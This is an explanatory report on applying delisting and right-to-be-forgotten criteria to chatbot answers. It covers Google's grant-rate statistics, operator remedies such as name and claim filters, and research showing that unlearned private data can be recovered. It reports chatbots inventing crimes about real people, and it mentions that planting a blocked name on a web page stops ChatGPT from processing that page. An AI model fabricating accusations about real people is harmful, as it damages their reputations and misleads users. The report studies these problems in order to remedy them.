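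When a chatbot answers from memory, the reviewer can still use the source criteria after finding a source that supports the claim. If that source is a newspaper article, the reviewer can consider the newspaper's standing, just as for a search result. It is not enough for the chatbot to name a newspaper, because the model may have invented the reference.

A requester's own earlier publication of the information should probably count less against them than it does in search. Suppose a man describes his depression on a public blog, where he can take it back, and deletes the post two years later. A search link to the post stops working, but a model trained on it may continue to repeat the diagnosis.

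There is no public interest in a fabricated claim to weigh against privacy, because the public's interest is in information and a claim that the model made up provides none. This holds for a minister as much as for a shopkeeper, so a reviewer who has established that a claim is fabricated doesn't need to consider the person's role in public life.

American defamation law protects some false statements about public figures to keep debate open. It does this through a fault requirement, which only limits when a speaker has to pay damages. It doesn't follow that the public benefits if an operator keeps showing a sentence it now knows to be false.

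Partly true claims need two steps. If a chatbot reported the French party funding investigation as a conviction, the operator would have to correct that error regardless of the public interest. It would then have to weigh whether the answer should mention a closed investigation from 1995 at all. A correction alone could still harm the man needlessly, because many readers will assume that anyone who was investigated did something wrong.

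### The shop owner's three complaints

Of the bicycle shop owner's complaints, only the one about her bankruptcy needs much weighing. She has a limited public role because she runs a business, and the bankruptcy relates to that role. A supplier who gives her credit or a customer who pays a deposit has some reason to care about her finances. But the bankruptcy was a local event fifteen years ago, and it does not by itself suggest dishonesty. Bankruptcy isn't sensitive data in the legal sense, so the stricter test doesn't apply.

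How she has done business since then matters most, as it did for NT1 and NT2. If she has paid her bills for fifteen years, a supplier learns almost nothing from the old bankruptcy and would learn much more from recent accounts, so the operator should keep the bankruptcy out of answers about her. If she has gone bankrupt twice more and still takes large deposits, the first bankruptcy is part of a pattern that customers have good reason to know about, so the operator should leave it in, with the date.

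Her home address is a much easier case. Customers need to find the shop, but it has moved out of her house, and they have no comparable reason to know where she lives. She agreed to the directory entry, but for a purpose that has ended. This resembles the EDPB's example of a firm's website that still shows a former employee's contact details. The possibility of an unwelcome visitor also counts in her favour, and she shouldn't have to wait for one before she can complain. Somebody who needs her address to serve court papers can get it in other ways.

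Once the reviewer has established that the fraud conviction belongs to a namesake or to nobody, the operator must remove the claim immediately, without any balancing. If the conviction were real, the claim might be the hardest of the three to remove, and the operator could be right to defend it. Fraud against customers is directly relevant to a person who still sells to customers, so a conviction from three years ago would almost certainly stay. After twenty years, a guilty plea and an honest career, she could make an argument close to NT2's, though his offence had not involved dishonesty.

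### Rules that developers write in advance

A delisting reviewer decides after somebody complains. Developers also give their models general instructions about personal information, which apply whether or not the person concerned ever complains.

OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists a rule to protect people's privacy and includes sensitive personal data under "restricted content". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the model should never provide instructions for building a bomb or detailed instructions for violating someone's privacy.

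Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the model should not supply restricted material even for research that seems legitimate, but it may work with material the user provides. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce it, and refusing would break the rules. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so reformatting it adds very little risk. But the model may not fetch restricted content from a link the user provides, so a user can't get around the rule by pasting the address of a people-search site.

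This exception fits the legal criteria fairly well. A club secretary who turns the club's own list into a spreadsheet doesn't help strangers build the kind of profile that worried the judges in Google Spain. The exception fits less well if someone uploads a hundred pages about a former partner and asks for a timeline of her movements. The user already has every page, but the timeline may reveal something that no single page does. OpenAI leaves some misuse of this kind to measures outside the model, such as monitoring and responding to reports, partly because the model often lacks the context to recognise it.

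The rule is stricter than European law on sensitive data. European law lets a search company keep a link to such data if it is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information, which might be the case if a head of government hid a serious illness. A ban with no exceptions for good reasons would not allow this, unless the developer defines sensitive data narrowly enough to exclude such a case. The rule also covers less than European law. An old bankruptcy or a spent conviction may already be in a newspaper, and whether it should still appear depends on facts about the person's later life that no general instruction can include.

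### A general rule or a decision on request

For search engines, European law mostly relies on requests. The Working Party states that search companies don't have to assess all the information they process, only what people complain about. The main advantage is that the requester brings facts nobody else has. A general rule to hide spent convictions would have protected NT1 as well as NT2, and a rule to show them would have left NT2 unprotected. Deciding on request also keeps information available by default and limits how many judgements a private company makes about what the public may know.

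But people can request removal only after they find out about the output. The people whose home addresses Grok gave to journalists had no chance to object beforehand. People who follow technology news or can pay a lawyer are also more likely to complain than others who suffer the same harm. A general rule protects everyone equally, and nobody has to send the operator their home address to have it hidden.

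There is also a legal reason for caution. The CJEU held that search companies' duties on sensitive data arise only when someone makes a request, because their responsibility comes from displaying links to pages that other people wrote. The EDPB similarly assumes that search companies do not produce information. An operator whose chatbot writes about a woman's illness can't easily claim that it only links to other people's writing, so a court may expect the operator to take precautions before she complains.

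General rules also have serious drawbacks. A model has to apply them within seconds, often without knowing whether a name belongs to a senator or a schoolteacher. It can't check whether the user is a worried tenant looking into a landlord or a stalker posing as one. If it refuses too often, few users will notice. A decision made on request at least involves a specific claim and a person who can explain why it matters.

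General rules are sensible where the legal criteria nearly always lead to the same result. The public interest rarely justifies disclosing home addresses, medical details or information about children when the person has no public role, so an operator gains little by waiting for each person to complain. Old debts, professional failures and criminal records depend too much on the individual case for a general rule.

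For criminal records, the operator can also treat answers from the chatbot's memory differently from answers based on retrieved sources. A general rule could stop the chatbot from accusing private individuals of crimes from memory, where it is most likely to invent a conviction. If it retrieves a newspaper report that clearly concerns the right person, it could give the conviction with its date and outcome until that person asks for a review. NT1's customers could then still find out about his conviction, and NT2 could submit his evidence for review.

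## What grant rates show about the weighing in practice

Google's reviewers have had to settle millions of questions that the legal criteria leave open, such as how heavily an old conviction should count against someone who has changed careers, or when a politician's home life becomes the public's business. The grant rate, the share of decided URLs that Google agreed to delist, gives some idea of the weights they used.

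Besides sorting requesters into categories, Google's reviewers label what each page contains and what kind of website it is on, as Google's *Updating our “right to be forgotten” Transparency Report* explains. Bertram and colleagues give the rates from January 2016 to May 2019:

| Grouped by | Category | URLs | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Name not found on the page | 278,087 | 100% |
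| | Personal information, such as a home address | 106,996 | 96.8% |
| | Sensitive information, such as health | 34,530 | 92.6% |
| | Miscellaneous | 226,681 | 70.4% |
| | Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% |
| | Written by the requester | 127,130 | 34.4% |
| | Professional information | 331,693 | 20.7% |
| | Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% |
| | Political | 48,784 | 3.4% |
| Requester | Minors | 104,976 | 77.2% |
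| | Private individuals | 1,582,249 | 46.5% |
| | Public figures outside government | 74,602 | 37.7% |
| | Officials and politicians | 65,933 | 13.2% |
| Website | Social media | 242,503 | 52.9% |
| | Directories | 295,349 | 52.8% |
| | News | 341,821 | 34.5% |
| | Government | 44,380 | 19.1% |

The content rows leave out misfiled URLs, such as incomplete addresses. The totals by requester and by website are almost half a million URLs higher and seem to include the misfiled ones, most of which Google would have refused. Rates are therefore easier to compare within a group than between groups.

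### What the contrasts suggest

Grant rates differed most between pages about a person's private details and pages about their work. Google delisted almost every page with a home address or phone number, but only a fifth of those about someone's business activities. The grant rate was also much higher for 118712.fr, a French directory of people and professionals (78.7%), than for societe.com, a directory of French companies (20.7%). In one case, Google delisted several directory pages that displayed a person's address and phone number. In another, it refused to delist a page showing someone's company directorships because the information was relevant to their profession and seemed neither wrong nor out of date.

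The connection to work also seems to explain why Google delisted 48.2% of the pages about crime in general but only 19.5% of those about crimes in a professional role. Both categories include convictions and acquittals. Google refused to delist an article about the long prison sentence that someone in a significant position at a major company received for attempted fraud. It agreed to delist an article about someone acquitted of domestic violence, even though, according to the article, the judge had seen no medical report on the victim's injuries.

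A change of career can reverse the result for the same page. Google delisted nude images from an adult webcam site because the person in them had since moved to a different line of work. It granted only 13.8% of requests about a similar site, camgirl.gallery, because most came from a few people who still worked as adult performers.

The grant rate for politicians and officials was less than a third of the rate for private individuals. Holding office clearly mattered a lot, though it didn't make everything public. In a talk about the study, Bertram and colleagues describe a former politician who asked Google to delist three pages about leaving politics over a drug scandal. Google agreed because the pages also gave the politician's home addresses. A Bulgarian politician asked Google to delist eleven pages about allegedly illegal professional conduct, some of which mentioned the politician's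 sexual orientation. Google refused because of the politician's current public role. The politician had also disclosed their orientation in a book, which EU law would have allowed Google to take into account.

Minors had the highest grant rate of any kind of requester, at 77.2%. Google even delisted an interview that a young survivor of a terrorist attack had given willingly, because of the survivor's age and the sensitivity of the subject. The rate for minors covers only people who were under 18 when they asked. The EDPB considers that a search company should usually also grant an adult's request to delist an embarrassing forum post they wrote at 14. Google's statistics would classify that adult as a private individual and the post as content the requester wrote, a category with a grant rate of 34.4%. That low rate doesn't mean that Google refuses such requests, because the category also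 includes ordinary posts that people wrote as adults.

Government pages had the lowest delisting rate of any type of website. Google says in its *Right to be Forgotten Overview* that it defers strongly to a government's decision to keep a page online and open to search engines. But rates varied widely between government sites. Google delisted 2.8% of the URLs from the Gazette, the British government's official journal, and 58.4% of those from the official bulletin of the Madrid region. Spanish law requires authorities to publish notices to people they can't otherwise reach, and many of the Spanish requests concerned such notices. In a case close to Costeja's, a notice summoned a person to city hall over a tax debt, and Google delisted all three URLs. But Google refused to delist a 2015 government page about a person who went to prison for managing several companies while under a bankruptcy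 order, information that future business partners would want.

### How the mix of requests affects the overall rate

Over the first five years, Google delisted 44.5% of the URLs it decided on, but hardly any type of request had a success rate close to that. The overall rate depends mostly on how many requests of each type people send.

The "name not found" category has a large effect on the grant rate. It covers pages that appear in the results for a person's name but don't mention the person. The name may be only in the web address, or the site may have removed it from the text. Google always delists these pages because someone who searches for the name learns nothing about the person from them. They made up 20% of the URLs in the content rows, and excluding them lowers the grant rate for those rows from about 55% to about 44%.

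The mix of pages in a category can also make it look less protected than it is. Google delisted a slightly smaller share of pages with sensitive information than of pages with ordinary personal information. Bertram and colleagues explain that phone numbers mostly appear in directories, where the public has little interest in them, while medical details appear more often in news articles.

A similar effect could explain why news sites have a lower rate than directories. To test this, suppose that reviewers looked only at what a page contained and ignored what kind of site it was on. Among the news pages people wanted delisted, 22.3% were about crime, 22.1% about professional wrongdoing, 17.6% about other professional matters, and so on. Multiplying each share by the grant rate for that content, adding up the results, and then reducing the total by about a sixth to allow for misfiled URLs gives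 an expected rate for each type of site:

| Website | Expected from content alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 52% | 52.9% |
| Directories | 51% | 52.8% |
| News | 36% | 34.5% |
| Government | 34% | 19.1% |

For news sites, the two rates are almost the same. Google's reviewers seem to have kept news articles mainly because of their subjects, and to have given only a little extra weight to their being written by journalists. The test may understate this weight, because about half of the pages about crime were on news sites, so the grant rate for crime already reflects how reviewers treated them. The gap for government pages is much too large for their subjects to explain, and it fits Google's stated policy of deference.

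The mix of websites explains less of the difference between countries. Grant rates ranged from 25% to 53% by country. People in Italy and the United Kingdom complain more about news articles, while people in France and Germany complain more about directories and social media. But if Google had applied its average rate for each type of site everywhere, the rates would have been about 47% in France and Germany, 44% in the United Kingdom, and 43% in Italy and Spain. Those rates span four percentage points, compared with an actual range of 28 across all countries.

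The rest may come from finer differences in content, from more misfiled requests in some places, or from small countries where a few requesters can shift the rate. National law also affects grant rates. Google considers local rules on spent convictions, so it might delist an article about a ten-year-old theft in one country and keep a similar article in another. An operator that finds different grant rates in two countries therefore can't conclude that its reviewers in one of them are too strict.

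### Whether Google has become more generous

Google's cumulative delisting rate rose from 43.4% in February 2018, according to Fortune (2018), to 44.5% in May 2019 and 51.3% by February 2025. Because a cumulative rate includes old decisions, the newer ones must have favoured requesters much more often. Google had delisted about 1.44 million of 3.23 million URLs by May 2019 and 3.03 million of 5.91 million by February 2025, so it delisted 1.59 million of 2.67 million between those dates, or about 59%.

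This estimate assumes that Google counted the same way throughout, but it didn't. Google corrected its totals in December 2019, and its weekly figures now show only 3.13 million URLs requested by the end of May 2019, fewer than the study counted as decided. The rate for later decisions could be anywhere from 57% to 59%, depending on whether the missing 100,000 URLs were mostly refusals or the usual mix of grants and refusals.

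URLs without a decision create a much larger uncertainty. Google's grant rate excludes URLs that are awaiting review or for which it needs more information, and by February 2025 there were about 900,000 of them, more than a year's worth. Google used to decide within six days, so most of these URLs are probably from incomplete requests that nobody followed up. In the 2019 study, Google counted many requests with errors as refusals and left almost no URLs undecided. If the 900,000 URLs also counted as refusals, the cumulative grant rate in February 2025 would be 44.5%, the same as in 2019.

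It seems unlikely that all of them belong among the refusals, since some requesters will still send what Google asked for. But the apparent rise could be largely a change in bookkeeping. Rates for particular types of content should be less sensitive to this problem. Surfshark's *Which countries exercise the “right to be forgotten” the most?*, from a company that sells privacy software, puts the grant rate for crime at 61% by the end of 2022, compared with 48.2% in the study. (The same page has Google removing six billion URLs, about two thousand times Google's own total, so its figures need some caution.)

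Even this increase may not mean that reviewers became more lenient about convictions. In Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, the crime category now includes pages that mention a person as a witness or victim, whereas the study's definition covered only convictions, acquittals and exonerations. Google has also added separate categories for very recent content and for official publications. If reviewers now count requests about very recent court reports, which they are likely to refuse, under recent content instead of crime, the grant rate for crime rises.

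Another possible cause is the growth in requests about Swedish people-search sites. DFRI's *How do I remove my personal data from open online websites* explains that many of these sites hold a publication certificate, which exempts them from the GDPR's right to erasure. Some let people hide their data, though a person may have to ask again later. This gives Swedes an unusual reason to turn to Google, since many people who can't get a page taken down will at least want it out of the search results for their name. One of the sites, MrKoll, had about 8.4 million searchable people, according to a complaint by noyb (2024), and a customer could buy information about any of them without giving a reason.

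Four Swedish domains are now among the ten from which Google has delisted the most URLs:

| Domain | URLs requested | URLs delisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| mrkoll.se | 77,213 | 57,541 | 75% |
| ratsit.se | 30,069 | 22,060 | 73% |
| birthday.se | 28,298 | 20,001 | 71% |
| krimfup.se | 19,250 | 16,881 | 88% |

These are high rates, but the four sites account for only about 155,000 URLs. Even if all of those requests came after May 2019, leaving them out would lower the estimated rate for later decisions from 59% to 58%.

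Sweden had a greater effect in 2024. Surfshark's *Overshared online?* (2025) counts more than 800,000 URLs from all countries that year and puts the overall grant rate at just over 60%. Nearly 200,000 of the URLs were Swedish, and about 130,000 of those were on directory sites. If Google delisted three quarters of the Swedish URLs, its rate for other countries was about 55%. Sweden's effect was probably no larger than this, because not all Swedish requests succeed so often. The grant rate for flashback.org, a Swedish forum, was below 14% up to 2019. The overall rate had also reached 56% in 2022, before requests about MrKoll increased sharply. Swedish directories may therefore account for the last few percentage points of the rise, but not for most of it.

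### Why a steady rate may still be wrong

All these figures come from Google, whose reviewers label a page while deciding whether to delist it, so the labels are less independent of the decisions than they look. A reviewer who thinks an accountant's conviction for tax evasion still matters to clients may label the page as professional wrongdoing and refuse the request. Another who thinks the conviction no longer matters may label the page as crime and agree to delist it. If that happens often, some of the gap in grant rates between the two categories comes from how reviewers choose the labels.

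In 2015, the Guardian found an earlier set of Google's request categories hidden in the source code of its transparency report. The data suggested that more than 95% of requests came from ordinary people, and that Google granted nearly half of the requests about private and personal information but less than a quarter of those about political and public figures. CIO's *Most Google de-listing requests are from everyday folk, leaked data shows* quotes a Google spokesman as saying that the company had stopped testing these categories because the data was not reliable enough to publish. Google replaced them with the current system less than a year later, and nobody outside the company has been able to test whether it is better.

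Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't publish the URLs with their labels and the reasons for each decision, because doing so would expose the people who had asked for privacy. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the small number of delistings that newspapers disclosed. In an earlier study of 283 such articles, 221 (78%) were about crime. In Google's own figures for news sites, crime and professional wrongdoing together made up 44% of the URLs. Newspapers may be more likely to publicise the delisting of a crime story than of other articles.

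Google's example decisions are helpful but too brief for anyone to judge whether they were right. In Belgium, a social worker asked Google to delist five articles about a person sentenced to seven years in 2006 for raping and abusing a relative and two other minors. Google kept four of them because of the severity of the crime, the sentence, and the time that had passed since the sentence ended. Readers can see why the crime weighed so heavily, but not how much time had passed, where the person now lives or works, or why a social worker made the request.

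Reviewers can also be consistently wrong. A judge overruled Google's refusal in the case of NT2, the businessman who had moved to a different field. If reviewers had refused a thousand similar requests, the grant rate would still have looked stable. Reversals by courts and regulators are a better test of whether decisions are right, but they only cover people who appeal.

A page can disappear from search results even when Google refuses to delist it, because its publisher can tell search engines to ignore it. One Italian news site had done this for roughly 20% of the URLs that people had asked Google to delist, including articles that Google had kept because of the public interest. Nobody could then find these pages through Google, even by searching for the event instead of the person's name.

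Public opinion shows how much circumstances matter, though it can't settle which decisions are correct. In *Right to Be Delisted?*, Lloyd and Umbach (2025) surveyed more than 20,000 people in five countries about invented cases in which the public had some interest in the information. In general, people felt warmer towards a search engine that kept the information available, but this depended on the details of the case. People in countries with a right to delisting were more likely to support it. Lloyd and Umbach conclude that experts who know the local context should review requests. Google lists the study among its own research.

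For a chatbot's operator, the main gap in Google's statistics is the lack of a category for false claims. A page that wrongly accuses a builder of fraud and one that accurately reports a fraud conviction may both count as professional wrongdoing. The operator therefore can't tell from the 19.5% grant rate how often people who complain about false accusations are right.

### Which requests a rule could decide

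Google's help pages now describe an automated first step that identifies straightforward requests, such as erroneous ones, and can decide them without a reviewer, though its transparency report still describes a manual review of every request. Google doesn't seem to publish how many requests software decides or how often it gets them wrong. A chatbot's operator could use grant rates to choose which complaints to decide automatically, but a high or low rate isn't enough by itself to justify automation.

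The best candidate is the equivalent of "name not found". When a chatbot makes a claim about a private individual and cites a page, software can check whether the page mentions that person. If it doesn't, the operator can remove the claim as soon as the person complains. In the Munich case, this check would have caught the overview's main error within seconds, because the law firm's article never mentioned the publishers.

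The rule also makes sense when the claim might be true. If a German newspaper has called a suspect only "the 43-year-old baker", a chatbot that worked out his name from other sources would undo that protection, so the operator should remove the name even if the chatbot guessed correctly. For public figures, the rule would remove too much, since an article may refer to a minister only by office. It also doesn't work for namesake confusion, because the page contains the right name and a reviewer has to work out whose it is.

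Home addresses and private phone numbers are almost as easy. Google refused only about 3% of requests in this category, and the former politician's case suggests that even a public role rarely justifies showing a home address. A mistaken automatic removal does little damage, because people who need the address for a good reason can usually get it elsewhere. But software could wrongly refuse the bicycle shop owner's request. Her address comes from a business directory, so the software might label it professional information, a category in which Google refuses four requests out of five. The operator should therefore let software grant these requests but send any refusal to a person.

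Medical details and other sensitive information can also be removed automatically if the person has no public role. The 7% of requests that Google refused covered about 2,600 URLs. Some of these probably concerned people like the Bulgarian politician, so a human reviewer should decide whenever the requester holds or seeks public office.

Low grant rates are a much weaker reason to automate refusals. An operator that automatically refused every request from a politician or official would have agreed with Google in 87% of cases, but it would have refused to delist about 8,700 URLs that Google did delist. Even the 3.4% rate for political content amounts to about 1,700 delistings. The only safe automatic refusal of this kind is for companies, which have no right to delisting under the GDPR and had a grant rate of zero. If a business carries its owner's name, as a one-person plumbing firm might,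 somebody still has to check whether the complaint is about the owner.

Cases involving crime, professional wrongdoing or other information about someone's work need a human reviewer. Google's decisions on crime were split almost evenly, so an operator can infer almost nothing about the right answer from the category alone. For professional information, the low grant rate could mislead a reviewer. The shop owner's bankruptcy would fall into this category, where about 80% of URLs stay in the results, but many of those pages are about what people do now, while her bankruptcy was fifteen years ago. The Spanish tax notice, which Google delisted, is a closer comparison. The reviewer should also know the country's rules on spent convictions and be able to read its court reports.

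An operator shouldn't copy Google's 34.4% grant rate for content that requesters wrote themselves, because Google refuses some of these requests when the person has a better option. It told one user who wanted a Facebook profile delisted to change the profile's privacy settings, which would hide it from every search engine. A chatbot that answers from memory may keep repeating the profile's contents after the user has hidden or deleted it, so the operator can't rely on Facebook's privacy settings to fix the problem.

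During the study, three categories made up 30% of correctly filed URLs: personal details, sensitive information, and pages that didn't mention the requester. Software could have handled these and the quarter of requests that failed because of errors, which is at most about half of the total. That would have saved reviewers much less than half of their time, because these are the quickest cases to decide.

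## Choosing a remedy and testing that it works

A delisting hides one link in search results for one name and leaves the page intact. Google may also delist the page for a second name, such as a nickname, if the requester explains the connection. A chatbot's operator has more ways to act on a complaint, and they differ in which users they affect and what information they leave in place.

### How far a delisting reaches

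In May 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to apply delistings to every version of its search engine. Google had removed links only from its versions for EU countries, so someone in Paris could find a delisted page by switching to google.com. Google then offered to hide the links from anyone whose IP address, which gives a rough location, placed them in the requester's country. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google 100,000 euros in March 2016. Google challenged the fine in France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

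In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law does not require search companies to delist a link worldwide. Many countries have no right to delisting or weigh privacy and freedom of information differently, and nothing in the GDPR suggested that EU legislators wanted to impose the right outside the EU. The court accepted that a link shown outside the EU can harm a person inside it, and that the legislators could have required worldwide removal. Within the EU, a search company must normally delist the link in every member state. Where necessary, it must also prevent users in the EU from reaching the link through a name search, or at least "seriously discourage" them. National authorities and courts can still order a worldwide delisting in an individual case after weighing the person's privacy rights against freedom of information.

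Google now shows users the version of its search engine for their location, whatever web address they type. Google says it delists pages from all its European versions and, on all its search services, uses location signals to hide them from users who seem to be in the requester's country. This suggests that a user in Spain who switched to a non-European version might still find a page delisted for someone in France. The Court left the French judges to decide whether Google's measures were sufficient.

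A chatbot's operator can make a filter depend on the user's location, but a change to the model's parameters affects everyone who uses the model. For accurate information, such as the bicycle shop owner's old bankruptcy, this is a reason to prefer a filter, which the operator can limit to Europe. But the public has no interest in a fabricated claim anywhere, so the operator should remove it worldwide.

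### The available remedies

An operator can intervene before the model answers, after it answers, or in the model itself. The times below are rough estimates, since operators publish very little about how long these changes take.

| Remedy | What it changes | Time needed | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a source from retrieval | Which pages the model can read | Hours to days | Answers lose a source | The model's memory and copies of the page |
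| Block a name | Every answer containing the name | Minutes to hours | Lost information, harm to namesakes | The model itself |
| Block a claim | Answers that make the claim about the person | Days | An extra check on some answers | The model itself |
| Add a correction | The text the model reads before it answers | Hours to days | Writing and updating it | The model itself, which may ignore the correction |
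| Unlearning | The model's parameters | Weeks | Engineering, testing, some loss of ability | Often, recoverable traces |
| Remove data before the next training | Future models | Months | Finding every copy | Current models and retrieval |

Staufer notes that operators usually rely on filters and retrieval because retraining is expensive, and that neither removes what a model has memorised. According to The Decoder, submitting OpenAI's removal form does not guarantee that personal information will disappear from ChatGPT's answers.

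### Dropping a source from retrieval

This remedy is the closest to delisting. The operator adds the page to a list, and the system skips that page when it searches for material about the requester.

Questions that don't mention her are harder to handle. If somebody asks which shops in the town have gone bankrupt, the operator could exclude the article from that answer too, but this would hide a piece of local history. It would do less damage to let the model read the article but keep her name out of the answer, though the operator would also need to check the finished answer. The Belgian courts chose a similar solution when they ordered *Le Soir* to replace the driver's name with an X.

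Google already lets website owners exclude their content from the generative AI features in Search. Google says the features then don't link to the content or use it to support their answers. In the United Kingdom, competition rules now require Google to offer publishers such a choice, The Decoder reported in June 2026. The rules also forbid Google from fine-tuning its models on publishers' content without consent. But the choice belongs to the publisher, so the shop owner would have to persuade the newspaper to give up traffic from Google's AI features. Still, the control shows that Google can keep content out of its AI answers without removing it from ordinary search results.

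### Whether delisted pages still feed AI answers

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a page that Google has delisted at someone's request also disappears from Google's AI answers about them. Google's help page says that its location-based blocking covers "all Google Search services", but it doesn't mention AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. Since AI Overviews are part of Search, the most natural reading is that Google should not use a delisted page to support an overview shown for the person's name.

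A search delisting may not carry over to AI answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (2024) describes a page whose owner had told search engines not to crawl it. The page's description no longer appeared in ordinary results but still appeared in an AI Overview. The site concluded that AI Overviews were slower to drop removed pages. This is weak evidence about delisting, because it concerned other kinds of removal and Google may have fixed the delay since. An AI system may also run several searches to answer one question. If one of them leaves out the person's name, a delisting tied to the name might not apply to that search, even though the final answer names the person.

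Other companies' chatbots have no list of the pages Google has delisted, and Google could hardly publish one without exposing the people who asked for privacy, so a requester has to complain to each operator separately. If a chatbot gets its results from another company's search engine, a delisting by that search engine may also keep the page out of the chatbot's results, but only when the chatbot's search includes the person's name.

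Google could easily test its own products by taking a random sample of the three million URLs it has delisted, asking AI Mode about the people concerned, and counting how many answers cite or repeat the delisted pages. Outside researchers could run a smaller version of this test with requesters who agree to share their cases.

### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer" and instead broke off its reply with an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A filter outside the model caused the block, and developers using OpenAI's API could still get answers containing the names.

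The filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. In 2023 he threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements before his 28-day deadline ended. Ars Technica infers that OpenAI blocked most of the other names after similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls this speculation, but also suggests that OpenAI responded to Scorza's deletion request by blocking the name. The evidence is less clear for the others. Turley, a law professor, had written publicly about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented, but said OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain, another law professor, said he had not asked for a block.

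The filter also removed accurate information. It blocked the false claim that Hood had bribed somebody, but it kept ChatGPT's users from learning that he was the whistleblower. Turley complained that the program had falsely accused academics and then "effectively erased" them.

The filter also affected people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Until OpenAI lifted the block, ChatGPT could not mention anybody called David Mayer. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes a theatre professor of that name in Manchester, who died in 2023 at the age of 94. He had trouble travelling, sending money and exchanging academic letters for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether his case had anything to do with the block. It said that one of its tools had flagged the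 name by mistake, and it soon lifted the block. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil with the name.

A name block can also interfere with tasks that aren't about the person. 404 Media reported that typing a blocked name anywhere in a message ended the chat. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could stop ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it.

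Operators may still find blocking names attractive because it takes almost no work. Techdirt says it may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats but isn't sustainable. Even a few thousand blocked names would make a chatbot useless for many ordinary tasks, since thousands of people can share a common name. A block might be reasonable for a day or two if a chatbot is accusing someone of murder and the operator has nothing better ready. Even then, it should apply only when the answer also contains a detail such as the person's town.

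### Blocking a claim

A filter on a claim looks for one statement about one person and leaves everything else alone. For the shop owner's supposed fraud conviction, it could work in three steps:

1. Software checks whether an answer contains her name or describes her in another way, for example as the owner of the shop.
2. If it does, a second model judges whether the answer says or implies that she committed fraud.
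3. If so, the system removes the statement, or asks the first model to write the answer again without it.

The first step keeps the cost down because very few answers mention her. The second is necessary because a chatbot can accuse somebody of fraud without using the word, for instance by saying she cheated her customers. An instruction and a one-word filter were enough in the Hamm case because the cosmetic company's chatbot covered a narrow subject and the claim involved a particular professional title.

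Users are more likely to get around a filter by accident if it checks their question rather than the answer. In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews for some questions about liver tests after the Guardian reported on them. According to the technology site Dataconomy, variations such as "lft reference range", which uses a common abbreviation, still produced overviews at first. Those overviews stopped appearing within hours of a second Guardian article. A filter that checks the answer is less likely to have this problem because it looks for the claim however the user worded the question.

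Suppose the chatbot mentions the conviction in 5% of its answers about the shop owner and the filter misses 2% of those. Then one answer in a thousand still mentions it. If fifty people ask about her in a year, the filter reduces the chance that at least one of them reads about the conviction from 92% to about 5%. This assumes that the filter's misses are random. If it always misses mentions in Polish, for example, it doesn't protect her when people ask in Polish.

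A claim filter also requires the operator to keep a list of people and the damaging claims the model must not make about them. If leaked or misused, that list could do more harm than the original answers. The operator should keep it separate from other data, let few employees see it, and store no more detail than the filter needs.

### Adding a correction

The operator can also store a short note about the person and give it to the model whenever someone asks about them. This is the closest equivalent to rectification, since it can supply the right information instead of leaving a gap. OpenAI said it could not correct the date of birth at issue in noyb's first complaint, but a note with the right date would probably have fixed most answers. The system would have to look up notes by name, because it couldn't include thousands of them in every conversation.

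Notes work less well for accusations. If the note says that the shop owner has no fraud conviction, the model may repeat this to a customer who only asked about bicycle repairs, and the customer may wonder why it came up. A better note would leave out fraud and tell the model to use only sources that clearly concern the owner of the bicycle shop. The model could then still use the court report when somebody asks about the convicted woman with the same name.

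A model can fail to apply a note, especially in a long conversation, so the operator should also use a claim filter when the accusation is serious.

### How much unlearning removes

Unlearning is more ambitious because it changes the model itself. Most methods continue training the model, adjusting its parameters to make the correct answer less probable for the data to be unlearned. Many also train on other data to keep the rest of the model's behaviour stable. A different method trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.

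Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether such methods remove private information or only hide it. They invented 400 people and gave each a birth year, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number. Each fact had four differently worded questions, making 6,400 question-answer pairs. They trained two models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, until both had memorized every answer. Then they applied five unlearning methods to one kind of fact about a few of the people.

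The researchers scored forgetting by how wrong the answers were, from 0% for perfect recall to 100% for the largest possible error. When they asked the models directly, several methods looked successful, with scores often above 80%. They then audited the models with full access to their internal probabilities. After one method had apparently erased every postcode, they recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information.

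The method that trained a model to refuse gave these results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Information | Apparently forgotten | Still forgotten after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Birth year | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

For birth years, the score reaches 100% at an error of 20 years, so a score of 3% means the recovered years were off by about seven months on average. For blood types, the auditors got nine out of ten right, while random guessing among the eight types would get one in eight.

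Hu and colleagues also trained a model without the data to be forgotten, and the same audit recovered almost nothing from it, which shows that the auditors were not just making good guesses. One of the five methods resisted the audit better than the others, but it also made the model forget less to begin with, scoring only 55% for birth years before the audit. A more thorough search still found traces of the postcodes and insurance numbers.

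The settings that made forgotten information hardest to recover also often made the model considerably worse at other things, while those that kept it useful tended to leave some of the information recoverable. The model that seemed to have lost every postcode answered direct questions about them with nonsense.

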